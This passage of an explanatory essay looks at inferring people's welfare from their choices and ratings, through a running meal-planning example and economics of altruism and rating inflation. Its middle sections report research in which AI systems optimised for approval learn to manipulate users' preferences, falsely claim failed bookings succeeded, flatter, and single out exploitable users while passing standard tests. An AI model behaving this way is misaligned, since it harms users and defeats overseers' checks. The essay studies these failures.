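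Bernard and colleagues attribute these effects to higher aspirations. They asked people what income and wealth they would like to achieve, and how much schooling they would like for their eldest child. Five years after seeing the documentaries, viewers gave higher answers, but their patience, attitude to risk and beliefs about the returns to farm technology had not changed. Viewers felt more in control of their lives six months after the films, but unlike the other effects, this had worn off by the five-year survey.

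The households already wanted more income before they saw the films. The median gap between the income people had and the income they wanted was more than half of the median target, so the films may not have reversed an adaptation. Bernard and colleagues also intended their questions to capture something close to the best outcome that people thought possible. A higher answer could therefore mean that someone wanted more than before, or that she had always wanted that much and now thought she could get it. Both explanations are also possible for the women in Andhra Pradesh who began to demand clean water.

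The trial is still a warning to anyone who infers preferences from choices. A program trained on data about how much these households worked and how little they spent on school before 2010 would have mispredicted what many of them would do after an hour of film. The size of the effect may be unusual, because most people in Doba watched television at most about once a year, which made the screening a memorable event. Bernard and colleagues are cautious about expecting the same effect elsewhere.

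The viewers also became slightly more satisfied with their lives, but the women in Andhra Pradesh became much less content. So an assistant can't tell whether new information has helped Asha by checking whether her ratings go up.

### New options, new information and time

The simplest test is to put large plates where Asha can see them, make sure she knows she may take one, and provide enough food that her children won't go without. If she had been taking small plates because she had no other option, she should now take a large one 73% of the time. If she took five more small plates, the odds against this explanation would rise by a factor of 148. But the odds between a small appetite and an adapted preference would not change, because she would be equally likely to take small plates in either case.

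New information may help with that. The assistant could tell her how much food a woman of her size and workload needs, or she could eat with neighbours who take larger meals. A small appetite probably wouldn't change, while a preference that depended on low expectations might. The result could still mislead. She might eat more for her health but still dislike large meals, or the assistant might have talked her into a new preference. Bernard and colleagues could compare their viewers with people who had seen a different film. An assistant in one kitchen has nobody to compare Asha with, though its designers could compare many households.

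The remaining test is to wait, since an adapted preference may fade once large plates have been available for a while. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of all women who had adapted would switch to large plates within a year, and that 10% of women with small appetites would also switch, perhaps because they had taken up heavier work. Switching would then be stronger evidence than not switching. If the assistant starts with even odds and Asha switches, it should raise the probability that she had adapted to 83%. If she doesn't switch, it should lower that probability only to 36%, because half of the women who had adapted wouldn't have switched by then either. In Ethiopia, the effects on aspirations were still noisy after six months and clearer after five years, so a few weeks of untouched large plates would be weak evidence that Asha had never wanted one.

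## When the system changes the preferences it learns from

An assistant that plans Asha's meals, talks to her about food and decides which dishes she sees can learn what she wants and also affect it. If its designers reward it for her approval, it can increase its reward either by serving her better or by making her easier to please.

Suppose Asha rated dinners more strictly than she does, giving three stars to a dinner as good as she expected and an extra star for each step better. The assistant could find a cheaper market and make dinner one step better, or it could tell her every morning that prices are terrible, so that she expects a dinner one step worse. She gives four stars either way. Reinforcement learning makes whatever led to a high rating more likely, so the assistant could learn to give gloomy forecasts without any intent to manipulate her, especially since they are easier to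 produce than better dinners.

### A reward function that can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe this problem formally. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system's actions change the situation but not the reward function. In their model, the person also has a cognitive state θ, which covers anything that affects how she evaluates what happens, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The model includes a transition function,

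T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

which gives the probability that action a, in situation s and with the person in state θ, leads to situation s′ and leaves her in state θ′. The system can therefore act on θ just as it acts on anything else.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist or remains one. If it does nothing, he goes back to his original views. He scores the two actions as follows.

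| | The system does nothing | The system shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original views | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system maximises the sum of Bob's ratings, each given by Bob as he is at the time. Over H steps, doing nothing earns 10H. Showing him conspiracy theories at every step earns −100 for the first step and 100 for each later one, which adds up to 100H − 200. Over two steps, showing him the theories earns 0 and doing nothing earns 20, so the system leaves him alone. Over three steps the totals are 100 and 30, and over ten steps they are 800 and 100. The system therefore converts Bob whenever it plans over more than two steps, even though he hated the idea at the start.

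The gains don't have to be this large. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for cases with two possible reward functions and a change that can't be undone. If the person's average rating after the change can be higher than the best average without it, by any margin, then a system that plans far enough ahead will make the change. Suppose Asha would average 4.8 stars if the assistant served her as well as it could, and 4.9 once it had talked her into expecting little. If the assistant lost 20 stars in bad ratings while persuading her, it would make up the loss after 200 dinners at the higher average.

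A shorter planning horizon removes this incentive but can create others. A website optimized only for the next click will show clickbait, even if its readers later trust it less. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

Defending Bob's conversion on the grounds that he ends up more satisfied means assuming that ratings from different times can be added up, and that 100 points from Bob as a conspiracy theorist count for as much as 100 from Bob before his conversion. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions. Bob would also have a reason to exaggerate his dislike of conspiracy theories if he knew the system would weigh it against his later enthusiasm.

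### Eight answers to whose evaluation counts

Bob's two reward functions recommend opposite actions, so a designer has to decide which to use and when. She can't avoid the decision by writing one reward function that treats his state of mind as part of the situation, because that function would still have to score the moment of conversion. The most natural way to score it is by Bob's view at the time, which is the rule that leads the system to convert him.

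Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, some of which fail in a different example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek longs to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate being a poet.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step, as she is then | Converts Bob |
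| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to every step | Converts Bob even if there is only one step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start, applied to every step | Keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one, and makes Derek a poet |
| Natural shifts reward | The person's as she would have become without the system | Can't help her improve on that course, and still makes Derek a poet |
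| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the system must not alter how she would have changed | Rules out teaching, and often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Shows clickbait, and makes Derek a poet |
| Privileged reward | That of one version of the person, which the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose the version, and serving it can still turn the person into someone else |
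| ParetoUD | That of every version she could become, none of whom may do worse than if the system did nothing | May permit only inaction |

Current systems resemble several of these. A recommender system that learns from clicks is closest to real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Training a chatbot on human comparisons is closer to final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded or flattered them. Carroll and colleagues present these matches as approximate.

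### Locking in a preference, or doing nothing

Using the person's initial preferences can entrench the views she started with, though it seems the safest choice because a system that ignores her later opinions gains nothing by changing them. The initial-reward system leaves Bob alone if he starts with his original views, but if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps showing him conspiracy theories. If he recovered, it would convert him again, because the conspiracy theorist he was at the start would want that.

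The same would happen to Asha if she had already learned to want little when the assistant learned her reward function. If she later ate with neighbours and started to want more, the assistant would treat her new appetite as an obstacle and would score better by talking her out of it. Freezing her preferences protects her from later manipulation, but it also preserves any effects hardship had on them before the assistant arrived.

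Regular retraining might not help. Carroll and colleagues point out that once a system has locked in a person's preferences, the person may express the same ones again. If the assistant asked Asha every month and praised small meals in between, she would probably give the same answer.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, avoids choosing between versions of a person. A plan is "unambiguously desirable" if every version the person could become rates it at least as highly as having the system do nothing. Among such plans, the system picks one that it can't improve for any version without making it worse for another. Under this rule, the system couldn't convert Bob or Derek, but it could still do things that every version of them would welcome.

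For Asha, this rule gives a veto to the version of her who has learned to want little. If doing nothing means small plates, that version scores any plan with a large plate lower than doing nothing. The assistant can add spices that both versions like, but it can't serve the larger meal that one of them needs. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action passes the test, designers should ask whether to build the system at all. That is good advice for a system that might convert Bob, but it doesn't help Asha, who stays hungry if nobody acts.

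### Training a chatbot on simulated approval

These examples show what an ideal planner would do, but real training methods might never find such strategies. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers repeatedly trained the chatbot on the conversations with especially good or bad feedback, using about 128,000 opening prompts in four settings.

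- In therapy conversations, users wanted support for something harmful, such as taking drugs, and the chatbot learned to encourage them.
- When a booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to discourage the user from travelling.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, the chatbot learned to leave out the risks. Users who went ahead enjoyed it and gave better ratings afterwards.
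- When users asked about politics, the chatbot learned to agree strongly with them, however extreme their views.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, and in the therapy setting it appeared even when only 2% of users rewarded it. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from descriptions of their character and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This would barely change an average over all users, and standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model.

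Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem. Mixing in safety data did little in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the training data, though it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training worked better overall. But in the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and more often talked users out of wanting them.

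That last behaviour is the closest to Bob's case. In the therapy and politics settings, the chatbot took advantage of what users already wanted, but here it changes what they want. Once it persuades a traveller that the weather in New York is too bad for a visit, the traveller, like the fox with the grapes, no longer minds that the booking failed and gives the chatbot a thumbs-up.

The experiment had no human users, and Williams and colleagues admit that the smoking setting is unrealistic. They argue that the results matter as long as a few real people give feedback like this, since the chatbot could find them. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce such strategies, but not how often real users would reward them. It also provides little evidence about prolonged persuasion, because conversations lasted only one or two turns, and training over longer ones was too unstable to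 show a clear increase in harm.

### What flattery does to people

Studies with human participants have mostly looked at sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with their users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how common it is in 11 models. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had voted that each writer was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

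They then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people read about a quarrel of this kind, imagined being the person in the wrong, and read a response that either endorsed that person's behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had made either flattering or frank. The table gives the difference that flattery made, on scales from 1 to 7.

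| | Imagined quarrel | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| How far they thought they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair things | −1.45 | −0.49 |

In both experiments, participants rated the flattering responses about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. The flattering model may have affected their judgement partly because it mentioned the other person less often. The results held up in the version Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published in *Science* under the same title, which covers three experiments and 2,405 people.

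The experiments compared a flattering chatbot with a frank one, so the differences could reflect confidence that flattery added, confidence that frankness removed, or both. Some participants may also have been right about their own quarrels. The experiments measured what people intended to do after a single conversation, not whether they apologised. Even so, the flattering chatbot made people less willing to make peace than the frank one did and got better ratings, so a company that trained on those ratings would get a more flattering chatbot.

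Everyday use provides similar evidence. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They looked for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, replace her value judgements with the chatbot's, or lead her to act against her own values. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common severe problem, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems received a thumbs-up more often than average.

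This is only a correlation, and people who rate conversations may not be typical users. Sharma and colleagues also found rare signs of actual harm. In about 50 cases, users sent personal messages that Claude had drafted and often regretted it immediately, making comments such as "it wasn't me". In about 50 others, users came to believe conspiracy theories and similar fantasies, and most of them kept believing. Users who regret sending a message can alert designers with a thumbs-down, but users whose beliefs have changed along with their ratings see nothing to complain about.

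### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into the problem with ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account. The company released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

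The update combined several changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the shift worse. It called this an early assessment, so the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy that could block a release. It went with the users' reactions, and later described this as "the wrong call". By Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and, on Monday 28 April, began restoring the previous version, which took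 about a day.

The company then promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a release, even when user tests look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people tire of, just as a longer horizon helps with clickbait. It wouldn't help in a case like Bob's, where the system raises long-term satisfaction by changing him.

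### Preferences that change anyway

To tell whether a system has changed someone's preferences, an observer needs to know how much those preferences would have changed without it. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2026) measured this for a moral question by asking people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney, given facts such as how many years of life each would gain and how many children depended on them. The analysis covered 404 people who completed three to five sessions, usually a few days apart. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that the researchers repeated throughout the study.

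On average, participants changed their answers to the repeated questions about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question, even though nobody was trying to persuade them. They changed more often when each patient had several points in their favour. Models trained on people's choices made more mistakes about people who changed their answers a lot. For one common method, based on the Bradley-Terry formula, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. For the least stable people, predictions usually got worse as time passed after training.

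Some participants increasingly relied on the one or two facts that mattered most to them. They may have worked out what they thought, in which case a system should follow their later answers. Or they may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, in which case their earlier answers are better evidence. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, even when researchers collect them over several sessions, because they don't reveal why someone changed.

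This makes a system's influence hard to detect in any one person. Suppose people without an assistant change 10% of their answers within two weeks, and people with one change 15%. The assistant probably caused about a third of the changes in the second group, but nobody could tell which ones.

### Teaching, therapy and manipulation

Teachers and therapists also change what people want, and we usually thank them for it. A pupil who finds poetry dull may love it after a good course. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, add that asking people about their preferences can shape those preferences, as can the design of the tools people use. A rule against all influence would therefore be impossible to follow and would forbid much of what makes a tutor useful, so designers need a way to tell good influence from bad.

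The formal model can't supply it. Carroll and colleagues show this with the example of Diana, who is lying on the sofa, tired. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she rates being nudged −100 and being left alone 10. Once she is exercising, she rates being nudged 100 and being left alone −100. Bob's case has the same ratings, and the actions have the same effects. An objective that uses only this information must treat the two cases alike, so if it leaves Bob with his original views, it also leaves Diana on the sofa. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but would object to converting Bob.

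A designer could try adding to the model whatever distinguishes the two cases, perhaps what people want to want. Diana may wish she were someone who exercised, even while she resents the nudge, and Bob presumably has no wish to become a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues agree that it may be useful to let people evaluate changes in their own reward functions. But the designer must then decide that these wishes should override people's other wants, which is a moral judgement she brings to the model. What Asha wants to want may also be no better a guide than what she wants, if she grew up believing that a good mother shouldn't be hungry.

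Another candidate is how the influence works. Sharma and colleagues call an interaction disempowering to the extent that it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, her value judgements less her own, or her actions less true to her values. By this standard, converting Bob is wrong if the theories are false, and nudging Diana is acceptable if exercise fits values she already holds. A good teacher's influence is also acceptable, because her pupils end up knowing more and judging for themselves. Kanwal and Tran similarly propose that changes in values should rest on good information, have the person's endorsement on reflection, and stay within limits that prevent manipulation. Endorsement raises difficulties, though, because Bob endorses his conversion once he has been converted.

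Good intentions are not a reliable sign of legitimate influence. Williams and colleagues had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before answering, and the chatbot almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. If a designer asked the system whether it was teaching users or manipulating them, the answer would be reassuring in either case.

Accuracy is the easiest of these standards to check. If Asha's assistant correctly tells her how much food a woman with her workload needs, it has given her a reason to change her mind, and she can check that reason herself. If it tells her that small meals prolong life, and they don't, it has manipulated her. But even if the gloomy forecasts about food prices are all true, the assistant is still repeating them because they raise its ratings. To catch that, someone has to look at what it mentions and what it leaves out.

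Influence that meets all of Sharma and colleagues' conditions may still leave Asha hungry. They apply their definition within whatever situation a person is in, so even a prisoner can be empowered in their sense if she understands her position and acts on her own values. Likewise, Asha could know exactly how little food there is, care most about her children, and take the smallest plate for their sake.

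## Choices and ratings made for other people's sake

If Asha takes the smallest plate so that her children can eat more, her choice will mislead an assistant that treats it as evidence of how much food is good for her, because she is choosing for the whole family. This can happen even if she hasn't learned to want little. Nobody has manipulated her, and she knows her options and picks the one she prefers.

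Economists often avoided this problem by assuming that people act in their own interest. Francis Edgeworth wrote in 1881 that the first principle of economics is that self-interest alone moves every agent, although he thought real people were mostly "impure" egoists. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, shows how economists can make the assumption true by definition. If a person's utility is defined as whatever her choices maximise, anyone who chooses consistently maximises her own utility, even if she is what Sen calls a "raving altruist". The definition misleads only when someone takes utility in this sense to be her welfare.

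### Sympathy and commitment

Sen distinguishes sympathy from commitment. A person acts from sympathy when other people's welfare affects her own. If knowing that a government tortures prisoners makes her sick, she also helps herself by helping them. If the knowledge doesn't make her worse off, but she thinks torture is wrong and is ready to do something about it, she acts from commitment. In the clearest cases of commitment, she expects her choice to leave her worse off than another option would.

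Suppose two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and is annoyed when he takes the large apple. The second boy asks which apple the first would have taken. "The smaller one, of course," says the first boy, and the second replies that he has nothing to complain about, since he has the smaller one. Sen points out that this reply would be fair if the first boy would have chosen the small apple out of sympathy, because he would then have lost nothing. His annoyance suggests that he would have taken the small apple on principle, and that he wanted the large one.

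When someone chooses from sympathy, an observer can still suppose that she picked what was best for her, once her feelings for others are included. The observer can't suppose this when she chooses from commitment. Sen also allows that an act of commitment may happen to benefit the person, as long as she would have done it even if it had left her worse off. So to identify commitment, an observer has to know her reasons and what she would have done in other circumstances.

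Asha may act from either motive. If she can't enjoy a meal while her children are hungry, the small plate may be the best dinner available to her. If she instead believes that a mother should feed her children first, she may go to bed wishing she had eaten more. Sen would say that in the second case she chooses against her preference. On Hausman's broader definition, she prefers the small plate in both cases. On either account, the assistant can't tell from her choice how well she has eaten.

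### A guest who never takes the largest apple

Choices made for other people's sake can also look irrational. Suppose a guest would like as big an apple as possible but thinks it rude to take the biggest. Her host offers her a small apple and a large one, and she takes the small one. The next day he offers the same two sizes and a very large one, and she takes the large one.

| On the tray | She takes |
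|---|---|
| Small, large | Small |
| Small, large, very large | Large |

She took the small apple when she could have had the large one, and then took the large one when she could have had the small one, which violates the weak axiom of revealed preference. Yet her choices are easy to predict from the rule "take the second-largest apple". Sen used examples like this in later work to argue that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without knowing what the chooser is trying to do.

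A program that doesn't account for the rule will infer the wrong preferences. Suppose it uses the Boltzmann formula, assigns one reward to each size of apple, and is given equally many choices from each of the two trays. The rewards that fit best are equal for the small and large apples and as low as possible for the very large one. The program therefore predicts that she will pick between small and large at random, though she always makes the same choice from each tray. It also infers that she strongly dislikes the very large apple, which is the one she would most like to eat.

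The program does even worse if the host always offers just two apples, because the guest then takes the smaller one every time. Her choices pass every test of consistency, but they rank the apples in the reverse order of how much she would enjoy them. The problem shows up only when she is offered three apples. Developers train chatbots on paired comparisons, which have the same weakness.

A designer who knows the rule can correct the inference by using Thoma's method and describing each option as the chooser sees it. The guest is choosing between a small apple and the last large one, which someone else might want, rather than simply a large one. But if the designer may add any feature she likes to the descriptions, she can make any sequence of choices look consistent.

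Asha could be following a similar rule. A woman with a small appetite wants a certain amount of food, whereas a woman who leaves the rest for her children may take the smallest plate however much it holds. If every plate held more food, the first woman would leave some of her dinner and the second would eat more. An assistant that recorded only which plate the second woman took would notice no change, because she would still take the smallest.

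### Generosity that passes the consistency test

Generous people usually pass the consistency test that the polite guest fails. In *Giving According to GARP* (the generalised axiom of revealed preference), Andreoni and Miller (2002) tested this with 176 economics students. Each student divided tokens between herself and an anonymous stranger. Most students faced eight versions of the problem, and the rest faced eleven. In a typical version, a student had 60 tokens, each worth one point to her if she kept it or two points to the stranger if she passed it on. Each point was worth 10 cents, and the experimenters paid out one of her decisions, chosen at random.

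Students gave away more tokens when the tokens were worth more to the stranger receiving them. They passed on an average of 14.8 of 40 tokens when each was worth four times as much to the stranger, and 3.4 when each was worth four times as much to themselves. When a token was worth the same to both, they gave away about 23%.

Only 18 students violated any of the axioms, and for most of them a tiny change to one choice would have removed the contradiction. Three students, or 1.7% of the total, had serious violations. The test was fairly demanding, since Andreoni and Miller calculated that 78% of people choosing at random would have failed it when it had eight problems, and 95% when it had eleven.

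The students were consistent in different ways. Forty of them, or 23%, kept everything. Another 25 always made the two payments equal, and 11 gave each token to whoever would get more for it. The rest fit none of these patterns exactly, but Andreoni and Miller could sort them by the closest one.

A student who always equalises the two payments would keep 40 of the 60 tokens and pass on 20, so that she and the stranger each get $4, even though she could have kept $6 for herself. Her choices maximise a well-behaved utility function, the smaller of the two payments, and an economist who had only this function could predict her choices accurately. But the function doesn't measure her own gains, because it gives $4 each a higher score than $6 for her and nothing for the stranger.

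Andreoni and Miller ask whether unselfish behaviour is "indeed self-interested", by which they mean whether a well-behaved ranking can express it. They show convincingly that it can. This doesn't settle whether the behaviour is self-interested in the ordinary sense, since the equaliser may have enjoyed being fair, or may have felt obliged and regretted giving up the $2.

She may also have wanted to look good. Andreoni and Miller mention two other studies that were double-blind, designed so that even the experimenters couldn't tell who had given what. Average giving was 9% in one and 15% in the other. The studies differed in other ways too, but the lower figures suggest that some people give partly because others might find out. That would be a third motive, distinct from sympathy and commitment, and it is compatible with perfectly consistent choices.

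### Is self-sacrifice possible?

Some philosophers think that a person's welfare consists in getting what she wants. If they are right, it is unclear whether Asha can give anything up by being generous. Overvold (1980) raised this problem as an objection to such theories in *Self-Interest and the Concept of Self-Sacrifice*.

1. What is best for a person is whatever she most wants, all things considered, when she has full information.
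2. When a person acts voluntarily, she does what she most wants to do.
3. So whatever she does voluntarily and with full information is best for her.
4. An act of self-sacrifice must be voluntary and informed, and it must be worse for her than something else she could have done.
5. So self-sacrifice is impossible.

The conclusion is hard to believe. Overvold imagines a father of modest means who gives up his life so that his insurance will pay for his four sons to go to college. He knows what he is doing and wants this more than anything else. According to the theory, he has done what is best for himself. The theory also implies that Asha gives up nothing when she goes hungry, if she understands the situation and wants the children to have the food.

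Overvold's solution was to count towards welfare only those desires that, roughly, involve oneself. The father's wish for his sons to do well then adds nothing to his welfare, so his death is a sacrifice. Heathwood (2011) objects in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice* that this excludes too much. If someone badly wants her team to win tonight and it does, a desire-based theory should imply that the evening went well for her in at least that respect. It would be even stranger to say that Asha is no better off when her children thrive.

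The limit is also hard to draw. Asha may want her children to eat, which is a wish about them, and also want to be a mother who feeds her children, which is a wish about herself. Only the second would count, but the same small plate satisfies both. *Overvold on Self-Interest and Self-Sacrifice* raises the related worry that, on this view, acting morally might never be against a person's interest.

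Heathwood keeps all the desires but changes how the theory counts them. For each life a person could lead, he considers the desires she would have while living it, rather than which life she prefers at the moment of choice. The best life for her is the one with the greatest balance of satisfied over frustrated desires. Had the father lived, he would sometimes have felt guilty about his sons' education, but he would have got over it and had decades of other desires satisfied. The longer life would therefore have been better for him, although he preferred the shorter one, so he did sacrifice himself. Heathwood thus rejects the first premise without excluding the father's love for his sons.

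It is less clear whether someone has made a sacrifice when the losses and gains all fall on the same evening. Heathwood describes Alice, who badly wants to go dancing with her friends but spends Friday night helping at a soup kitchen because she thinks it right. She stays all evening, so it seems that she most wants to be there and therefore gets more of what she wants than she would have at the disco. Heathwood replies that this doesn't follow, because the theory also counts the desires she would have had at the disco, such as to go on dancing to the song that was playing. If she would have had enough of them, she has made a sacrifice.

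A critic can change the story so that Alice would have spent the whole time at the disco wishing she were at the soup kitchen, and would hardly have enjoyed the music. Heathwood accepts that she then gives up nothing, which he finds plausible, and adds that people can still admire her for going. The trouble is that, on this theory, the more a person cares about others, the less she sacrifices by helping them. If Asha would be miserable with a full plate in front of hungry children, a small plate is the best dinner she could have had, and only a less devoted mother would be making a sacrifice by taking it.

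An assistant doesn't have to decide between these theories, because none of their solutions lets it infer Asha's welfare from her choices alone. If only some desires count, the assistant has to find out which of them she acted on. If her welfare depends on what she would have wanted in a life she didn't choose, a record of her choices won't include that. The assistant could keep the inference only by accepting all five steps, and then it would have to treat every informed choice she makes for her children as the best thing for her.

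### Ratings that protect someone else

People may also give a rating for someone else's sake. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) studied a large online marketplace where employers hire people for remote work such as programming and data entry, then rate them from one to five stars. The average rating rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of perfect ratings rose from 33% to 85%. Average ratings also rose in four other marketplaces, including one for renting homes.

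The work might have improved, so Filippas and colleagues compared the public ratings with private feedback from employers. The site had promised not to show this feedback to workers or other employers. Over nine months, the private scores fell while the public ratings for the same jobs rose slightly. Of the employers who said in private that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28% gave four stars or more in public. Employers who gave good private feedback almost never gave a bad public rating.

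To study a longer period, Filippas and colleagues trained a program to predict star ratings from the written comments in early reviews, then applied it to later ones. Actual ratings rose from 3.96 to 4.86 over about ten years, but the ratings predicted from the comments rose only to 4.25. By this estimate, about two thirds of the increase was inflation. Employers who called the work "terrible", for example, gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. The true share of inflation may well be higher, since people's language can inflate too.

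Employers might have been afraid of angry workers, or reluctant to damage someone's chances of further work. A change in March 2015 helps separate these explanations. The site began to publish each worker's average private score, and updated it only after five new scores, so that workers couldn't tell who had given which. An employer still had little to fear from any one worker, but a low score could now keep that worker from getting a job. Private scores began to rise at once, while the tone of the comments hardly changed.

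This is good evidence that some employers were protecting the workers, but the effect was modest. Private scores rose by an average of about 0.13 on a ten-point scale compared with what the comments predicted, though the gap was still growing. Filippas and colleagues also acknowledge that workers may have started telling employers how much the private score mattered, in which case some of the rise came from pressure rather than kindness.

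### What inflated ratings can still show

Rating inflation makes good ratings less informative but leaves bad ones as informative as before. In a simple model from Filippas and colleagues, half of all workers are good and do a satisfactory job 80% of the time, while the others do so 20% of the time. If all employers rate honestly, a worker with one good rating has an 80% chance of being a good worker. If only a quarter of disappointed employers give a bad rating and the rest give a good one out of kindness, that chance falls to 54%, barely above the 50% chance for a worker with no ratings. A worker with one bad rating has a 20% chance of being good in both cases, because every bad rating still comes from a disappointed employer.

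A program that learns from approval should therefore not treat five stars and one star as equally strong evidence in opposite directions. It also needs an estimate of how reluctant people are to complain, which can't be made from the stars alone. Researchers could estimate this reluctance in the marketplace because they could compare the public ratings with private scores and comments.

With enough ratings from different people, an observer can still learn a great deal. In the example, a good worker would get about one bad rating in 25 jobs, and a poor one would get five. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) similarly estimate in *Learning from Online Ratings* that after 25 transactions, eBay buyers can identify a seller's type more than 95% of the time, although the ratings are biased.

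Asha's assistant can't rely on this, because all its ratings come from one person. If she gives five stars out of kindness today, she will probably do the same tomorrow, so a hundred such ratings are little better than one. Adding other users wouldn't solve everything either. Arbel (2024) argues that reviews are also biased by who takes part and by people's wish to give socially acceptable answers, and that most reputation systems share these problems.

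How far this applies to Asha depends on who or what she thinks she is rating. Filippas and colleagues expect less inflation where people rate products, because a bad rating then does little harm to anyone they have dealt with. Asha has no reason to spare the feelings of a meal-planning program. But if a neighbour delivers the food, she may worry that a low rating will get the neighbour fired. Or she may give five stars because she fears complaints would end a scheme that feeds her children.

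Telling Asha that her ratings are private may not be enough to make them candid, because private scores in the marketplace rose once they affected someone's work. Her ratings are also meant to have effects, since the assistant uses them to change the meals. Designers would help by making sure that a bad rating changes only the menu, and telling her so. The assistant could also ask her to describe the dinner in her own words, since employers revealed in their comments some of the disappointment they left out of their star ratings.

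## Separating and adding up preferences that include other people

If an assistant knew how much weight Asha gives to her children's dinner, it could allow for that and work out what she would want for herself. A common way to represent the weight is with a single number, λ. Her effective reward, the one that determines what she does, is then

R = (her own reward) + λ × (the other person's reward).

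If λ is 0, she considers only herself. If it is 1, she counts the other person's gain as much as her own, and if it is negative, she would rather the other person did badly.

Suppose either Asha or her child can have a large plate of food, and the other gets a small one. The large plate is worth x more than the small one to Asha and 3 more to her child. If λ is the weight she gives her child's gain, she gives up the large plate when x is less than 3λ. A woman who considers only herself may give it up because she has a small appetite, while a hungry woman may give it up because she cares about her child. If both follow the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, they can give it up equally often.

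| | x | λ | Takes the large plate when the child could have it | Takes it when nobody else could |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small appetite | −0.5 | 0 | 38% | 38% |
| Devotion | 1 | 0.5 | 38% | 73% |

From the choices Asha makes with her child there, an observer learns only that x − 3λ = −0.5, which infinitely many pairs of x and λ satisfy. If he also sees her eat alone, he can learn x and then calculate λ. This works only if the food she leaves can't reach the child. If her leftovers from a lunch by herself go into the children's supper, she is still choosing for them. The observer also needs to know that the plate is worth 3 to the child. Otherwise he learns only that λ times the child's gain is 1.5, which could mean mild concern for a very hungry child or strong concern for one who is nearly full.

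### Watching people in different company

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, extend this idea to groups of people who affect one another over time. In their model, each person's λ is the weight she gives to the average of her companions' own rewards. They assume everyone follows the Boltzmann formula, given how the others behave.

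An observer who watches only one group can't recover people's own rewards, even knowing every λ, for the same reasons that one person's behaviour usually fits many reward functions. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that if each person appears in two suitably different groups, the observer can recover every λ exactly, and everyone's own rewards up to an added constant. With groups of three, four people in total are enough.

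A person's companions affect what happens after she acts, so each group gives her a different set of probabilities for moving from one situation to the next. Villin and Dimitrakakis call two groups "suitably different" if the matrix combining these sets has rank 2S − 1, where S is the number of situations. The observer then can't make a wrong λ fit her behavior by adjusting the value she expects from the future. He could try adjusting her own rewards instead, but the adjustment he needed would depend on what her companions wanted and did, so one that worked in one group would fail in the other.

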